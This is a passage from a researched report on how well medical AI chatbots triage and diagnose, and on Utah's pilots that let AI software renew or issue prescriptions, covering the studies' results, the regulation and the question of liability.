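| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

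### Details left out, good suggestions dropped

Accuracy fell in two steps. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. Then participants had to pick an answer out of the conversation, and the rate fell by half, a larger drop than the first.

Participants were poor at telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 39% of these were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

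Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they could get. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

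The participants were not ill, which could bias the results either way. Patients usually know their own pain better than a paragraph they have just read, but they may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

### Why simulated patients didn't predict this

Testing with real people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten scenarios and the same three models. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time.

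The simulated patients also failed to show where real people would have trouble. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to the real participants' success, and their success at choosing actions was only weakly related. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people varied much more.

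The likely reason is that a model playing a patient doesn't have the difficulties that real people have. It has the scenario in its prompt, describes symptoms clearly, and can recognise a sensible suggestion. The simulated patients in the MIRA study may have made that task easier in the same way. Exam questions didn't predict real users' results any better. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

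### Testing ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test the next month. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which gave 960 answers. For each answer, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

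For half of the vignettes, the doctors considered only one level correct:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (under-triage) and overestimated it in 83 of 128 answers about minor complaints (over-triage). It usually told people with minor complaints to book an appointment and never sent them to an emergency department.

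The chatbot over-triaged minor complaints in 61 of 64 answers when given only symptoms, compared with 22 of 64 when the vignette included test results. People at home seldom have blood results, so the symptoms-only figure is closer to ordinary use.

The 52% error rate for emergencies that newspapers reported is based on only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the chatbot listed rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate check with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent every patient to the emergency department, so the 52% doesn't apply to emergencies in general. But asthma and ketoacidosis get worse over hours, and people are more likely to ask a chatbot about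 a slow decline than a sudden collapse.

The test also revealed a fault in how the chatbot handled suicidal thoughts. The chatbot is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case description gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company said people talk to the chatbot over several messages, according to Medical Economics. The researchers had told the chatbot to choose a level without asking any questions. They did not test rival products such as Microsoft's Copilot Health or Amazon's Health AI.

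Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by running the same vignettes through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency vignettes, the results depended heavily on the form of the question and the answer:

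| Form of the test | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 21% |

All the free-text answers that counted as errors advised the patient to see a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scoring classed this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of these answers thought they were safe.

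OpenAI's objection is partly right, because one letter is a poor summary of advice like that. But across all 60 vignettes, accuracy was no higher with patients' wording and free-text answers (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%). Conditional advice also works only if the patient checks the reading and acts on it, and people in the Oxford experiment often failed to use good advice.

### More caution or less

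Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot about a sudden headache, and 100 of them have a bleed around the brain. The chatbot can't be certain who they are, so its developer has to decide how suspicious a description must be before the chatbot tells someone to go to hospital. Three settings might work out like this:

| Setting | Bleeds sent to hospital | Bleeds told to wait | Others sent to hospital |
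|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 1,980 |
| Cautious | 98 | 2 | 4,950 |

Moving from relaxed to middle catches 20 more bleeds and sends 1,485 more people to hospital unnecessarily, or about 74 for each extra bleed caught. Moving from middle to cautious catches only eight more bleeds and sends another 2,970 people unnecessarily, or about 371 for each. As with a treatment threshold, the choice depends on how the harm of a missed bleed compares with that of an unnecessary trip. As in the Thai eye clinics, an unnecessary trip is a greater burden for people who live far from a hospital. If thousands of people make such trips, they also delay care for other patients.

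In an older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, the symptom checker Ada agreed with doctors about 23 of 37 emergency patients, and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 agreed about 22. But their errors leaned in opposite directions. Ada's advice was unsafe for five patients and too cautious for nine, while ChatGPT's was unsafe for 15 and too cautious for none. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors about 28 patients, and its advice was unsafe for eight and too cautious for one.

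Making ChatGPT Health more or less cautious overall would not have fixed it, because it was too relaxed about some emergencies and too cautious about minor complaints. More caution would have sent even more people with sore throats to a doctor. To reduce both kinds of error, the chatbot has to reason better or learn more about the patient. For example, it could ask a patient with a headache whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, which is typical of a brain bleed.

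### Newer models and better questions

Newer models make fewer triage errors on written questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. In high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. But the models in the Oxford experiment already named a relevant condition almost every time when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could have closed little of the gap there.

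Better questioning looks more promising. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot. One answered health questions and let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot asked the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own.

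Only 1,228 people in the trial reported a diagnosis, and the researchers could not check those reports. Interviewing can recover details that users would have left out. But the trial measured whether the chatbot reached the right diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether users would act on the right suggestion. Their failure to do so was the larger problem in the Oxford experiment.

There is less evidence on that second step. In Tan and colleagues' trial, people used either a plain chatbot or one that guided them in preparing for a doctor's visit. Among those who answered a survey, 81% of the guided group felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67% of the others. That confidence doesn't show that they chose well, and clinicians' ratings of the conversations didn't track the users' own. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte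 and colleagues that did look at the care people sought. After using an AI symptom checker, people were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

Models may still ask worse questions than doctors. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in about 27%. The doctors asked questions that distinguished between the most likely diagnoses, while the models tended to ask general questions, and misleading answers easily threw them off. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a chatbot's first task is to help people turn a vague worry into usable information, and that most tests skip this step because they start with a finished description.

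### AMIE, a chatbot built to take a history

Google designed AMIE to take a medical history and trained the first version partly on simulated conversations with an AI patient. A critic model commented on each conversation, AMIE produced an improved version, and Google added that version to the training data.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared the chatbot AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Actors trained to play patients had text conversations with both, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians rated it higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26, including several for empathy and communication.

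AMIE's advantage came from interpreting the information better, not from asking better questions. When the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations, it diagnosed about as accurately as it did from its own. The format was also unfamiliar to the doctors, few of whom normally see patients by text chat. In a later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans for simulated patients over several visits were at least as good as those of primary care doctors.

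The version that talked to real patients ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training. It followed fixed stages set out in its instructions. Before suggesting a diagnosis, it summarised its understanding and asked the patient to correct it, which guards against the missing details seen in the Oxford study.

In the Boston feasibility study, 100 primary care patients with urgent appointments completed a conversation with AMIE, and 98 of them then saw a doctor (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a conversation if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the chat, was at risk of clinical harm, or asked to stop, but they never had to. They stepped in with a comment three times, once to rule out a possible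 emergency, once to make clear when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic's staff had also ruled out emergencies before inviting anyone, so the study provides little evidence about whether AMIE would catch one.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one reviewers settled on eight weeks later for 88 of 98 patients. That diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55. Physicians who didn't know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's judged them about as good as those of the doctors who saw the patients, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

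This comparison is imperfect because the doctors could read AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have seen AMIE's suggestions.

A reviewer rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had mentioned cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The researchers say their evidence does not yet support letting AMIE diagnose or triage on its own.

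### When there is no doctor to ask

The argument for chatbots is strongest for people who would otherwise get no advice. About 70% of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights (2026), and people who live more than 30 minutes from a hospital send about 580,000 health messages a week. The 70% is about what we would expect if people asked at all hours, since a clinic that opens for nine hours every weekday is closed for 73% of the week. But someone who is worried at two in the morning still has to choose between a chatbot, a search engine and guessing.

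The Oxford control group had much the same alternatives, and the chatbots of 2024 did not help people choose better than that group did. If chatbots are now worth using where care is scarce, it would have to be because of the newer models and the interviewing, which nobody has yet shown to improve the decisions of people without a doctor.

Triage errors also have different consequences where doctors are scarce. Telling someone with a sore throat to see a doctor within weeks is slightly wasteful in Boston but useless where there is no doctor. Missing an emergency does less harm if the patient would have stayed home anyway, but false reassurance may stop someone who was about to leave for a distant hospital.

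The research has mostly left these people out. The Boston study accepted only patients who were already registered at the practice, had English as their main language and could use a computer rather than a phone. In Google's simulations, the earlier version of AMIE was less accurate with patients who had poor English.

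## Renewing prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Americans who take a drug for a long-term condition usually get a prescription with a fixed number of refills. When these run out, a clinician has to authorise more, and a patient who can't reach one in time may be left without the drug. In January 2026 Utah began testing whether a chatbot from Doctronic could renew such prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce described the programme as the first approved in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

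In the pilot's first phase a doctor still approves every renewal. The plan is to remove that step.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks them against Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

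Otherwise the chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether there are new side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. The software then compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the patient to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and so can pharmacists, who can see that an AI system issued the renewal. A renewal costs $4, and the company offers a free video visit when the software doesn't renew the prescription, according to Medical Economics (2026).

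The software can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of drugs ranges from vitamin D to powerful blood thinners, but leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can become addicted to them.

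A renewal is easier than a first prescription because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The software only has to find out whether anything has changed, but wrongly refusing a renewal and wrongly granting one can both be dangerous. Suppose the man with chest pain has had his blocked artery opened and now takes clopidogrel, which is on the list and helps prevent clots. If the software refuses to renew it and he runs out, a clot could block the artery again. If it renews the drug while he is bleeding slowly from an ulcer, the bleeding may get worse. Passing him to a physician is the safest default if the physician answers before the tablets run out.

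The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician checks each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

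### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main percentages. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. A second physician then looked at those. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. Per 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

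| What the software did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither was ready to approve | 22 |
| Passed to a physician | Right to do so | 193 |
| Passed to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the first phase covers 250 patients, as in the agreement, the results come from at most 250 patients, but there could be more cases than patients because some patients renewed several drugs.

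The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 596 of the 720, or 83%. The state makes a better argument in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, which reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

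All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the man on clopidogrel has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, his risk of bleeding goes up. He can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so Surescripts may have no record of it. If he doesn't mention it to the chatbot, the reviewer sees nothing wrong and approves the renewal. Reviewers who know what the software recommended may also be inclined to agree with it.

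About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its software and physicians disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had approved every renewal, so these results reflect the software's safety with a doctor checking it. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards protect ordinary users. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

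Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which it attached to its proposal. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

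Suppose the first phase ends with 250 renewals, one per patient, and no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

So a perfect record in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 12,000 serious errors in a million renewals. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

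| Renewals checked, with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate | Errors per million renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below these limits. But if it were one serious error in 1,000 renewals, or 1,000 in a million, there would still be a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250.

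The acceptable rate of serious errors depends on what would happen to patients without the service. If 5% of its users would otherwise have run out of their drug, and one in 100 of those would have come to serious harm, the service would prevent 500 cases of serious harm per million renewals. It would then do more good than harm only if its own errors caused fewer than 500. Showing that would take about 6,000 reviewed renewals without a serious error. The first two phases provide 1,250. If physicians then review 10% of renewals, the remaining 4,750 reviews would take another 47,500 renewals.

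Press reports differ from the agreement on how many cases physicians will check. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test than 250 in total. The 1.2% limit would then apply separately to blood thinners, the class in which a mistake is most likely to kill, whereas a total of 250 patients may include only a few who take them. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires checks on all of them.

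There is also no good figure for doctors' performance to compare with these limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. It adds that precise national data on how closely clinicians check renewals are limited.

### The doctors' objections

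On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the state had told them about the pilot only after it was live. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because the doctor has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions, and whether the drug still works. They wrote that patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

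The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June to support a cautious approach. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It also argued that agreement between the software and physician reviewers doesn't by itself prove the software is safe to use without them, and that physicians should stay involved because reviewers wanted more information in some cases. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval.

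The *JAMA Health Forum* commentary notes that some doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a visit and check for other problems. If software renews the drug in minutes, the patient has less reason to come. The agreement reduces this problem by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

### The replies on access and lapsed medication

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), sent the day after the board's letter, two state officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were getting the usual standard of care. This answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, which were its main concern. The officials also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch,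 and they invited the board to examine the data.

The main argument from the state and the company is that people are harmed when they stop taking their drugs. In the memorandum, the office cites estimates that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Patients in Utah can wait weeks or months to see a new doctor, and one survey found that 22% of the state's adults had no primary care provider.

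These figures overstate what a renewal service can do. People also stop taking drugs because of side effects or because they forget, and Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the medicine. A $4 renewal helps someone who has run out of refills and can't get an appointment. Nobody has measured how many of Doctronic's users are in that position and how many would have got the same renewal from their own doctor a few days later.

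The board compares the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, while the state compares it with what often happens in practice. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can already give an emergency refill of many drugs from the dispensing record alone. But these refills are usually short. In Utah, they cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the patient still has to go back to a prescriber.

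In the memorandum, the office openly acknowledges weaknesses in the state's own comparison. Emergency doctors often lack records too, but they can at least examine the patient, and missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. A pharmacy record lists the drugs a patient has collected, while a doctor's record also has blood tests, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and hospital visits. If the man with chest pain also had diabetes and asked to renew metformin, a common diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail, Surescripts would show that he had been collecting it, but only his health record would show his weak kidneys.

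The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the health record, because that would exclude many people without a regular doctor. Doctronic must instead recommend on the first or second visit that the patient either share their record or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both. The office considered this safe enough because physicians were reviewing every renewal and the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But physicians will stop reviewing every renewal in the later phases, and the claim about the drug list isn't quite right. The list included apixaban, a blood thinner, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before the software renews apixaban, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone.

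The office also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list. For three blood thinners, including clopidogrel, it wanted the software to ask patients about bruising, black stools, painkillers such as ibuprofen and planned operations, and to send anyone who answered "yes" to any question to a physician. According to the state's slides, it has since removed one drug, tightened the requirements for records and begun an independent evaluation.

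### Still in the first phase, with new pilots alongside

Seven months after the launch, a physician was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company had hoped for faster growth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, had said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, and the company could ask for one extension of up to a year.

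Meanwhile, Utah has gone beyond renewals with another company, Nolla Health. In October 2026, Nolla began a pilot in which software writes first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Adults in Utah submit photographs of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses from a fixed set of treatments. It prescribes only creams and other products applied to the skin, and doesn't treat severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

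For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. Even if all of the first 100 prescriptions are sound, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 3%.

The smaller test is easier to defend here because the stakes are lower. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, unlike a renewal, but a photograph shows most of the evidence for mild acne, and the wrong cream usually does little more than irritate the skin. Renewing a blood thinner for the fifth time can be far more dangerous, so whether a prescription is new is a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

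The state has about 40 more proposals to consider. August AI, another company, has permission to renew prescriptions but had not started by early October. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and new prescriptions for antibiotics. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company gets approval for a modest tool and then expands it with less scrutiny.

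### Who can let software prescribe

In the United States, states license doctors and the federal government regulates medical devices, and software that prescribes falls under both systems. Doctronic's executives regard such software as part of the practice of medicine, which the states oversee, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

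A 2024 law lets Utah's AI office waive state rules for a limited time so that companies can test new products. Under its agreement with Doctronic, the state won't enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for the renewals. It also won't discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal for relying on the software, as long as that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The software is exempt from some rules for remote care and doesn't have to keep patients' medical records. These waivers hold only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement, which either side can end at any time.

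A state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot leaves several federal questions open, including whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether federal law lets anyone except a licensed human prescribe. The same questions apply to Doctronic. The FDA's January 2026 guidance gave companies more leeway with decision-support software, but the exemption in the Cures Act covers advice to health professionals who can check the basis for it. Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients, and in the last phase no clinician would look at most of its renewals.

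The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot can therefore continue, but the law remains unsettled and the agency could change its mind. It also means no federal reviewer has checked the evidence. The first autonomous eye-screening system had to pass a trial before the FDA authorised it, whereas the Utah system is being tested while patients already use it.

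Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah's slides list a licence for software among several long-term options. Under this option, the software would pass an FDA evaluation, work through a "digital residency" under state supervision, and then face continuing enforcement, much as a doctor does. A doctor's mistake usually affects one patient at a time, whereas a fault in the software could affect every patient who takes a certain drug, and an update could change the software after it had passed. However, Doctronic has to log every decision, so an investigator could find all the affected patients, which is rarely possible when a doctor keeps making the same mistake.

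The European Union divides authority in a similar way. Software that decides on treatment generally counts as a medical device and needs a certificate before a company can sell it, but each country makes its own rules about medical practice. So the German mammogram software could get a European certificate to clear scans alone while the German guideline still required two readers. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. At the end of 2025, most of these were due to start in August 2026, with some deadlines as late as August 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, though the European Commission had already proposed a delay. The EU has no general equivalent of Utah's decision to let a company prescribe while it gathers the evidence.

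### Who is liable when no clinician decides

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it harms the patient, but nobody knows yet who is responsible when software issues it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts haven't settled this question, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Utah's waiver doesn't stop an injured patient from suing, and Doctronic has to protect the state agencies involved from any claims that result. But when the pilot began, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and stated that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical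 judgement. According to the state's slides, the terms now make liability clearer. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for the software.

The maker of the eye-screening system accepted liability for its errors, but its trial had measured how often the system makes them, and those errors rarely cause harm quickly. A company that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs has no such measurement, and some of its errors could kill a patient within days.

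The error rate matters partly because the cost of insurance depends on it. Suppose one in ten patients who come to serious harm wins a claim, and the average award is $100,000. If one renewal in 100,000 causes serious harm, claims cost 10 cents per renewal. At one in 1,000 they cost $10, more than the $4 the patient pays, and at 1.2% they cost $120. A first phase with no serious errors would be compatible with all three rates.
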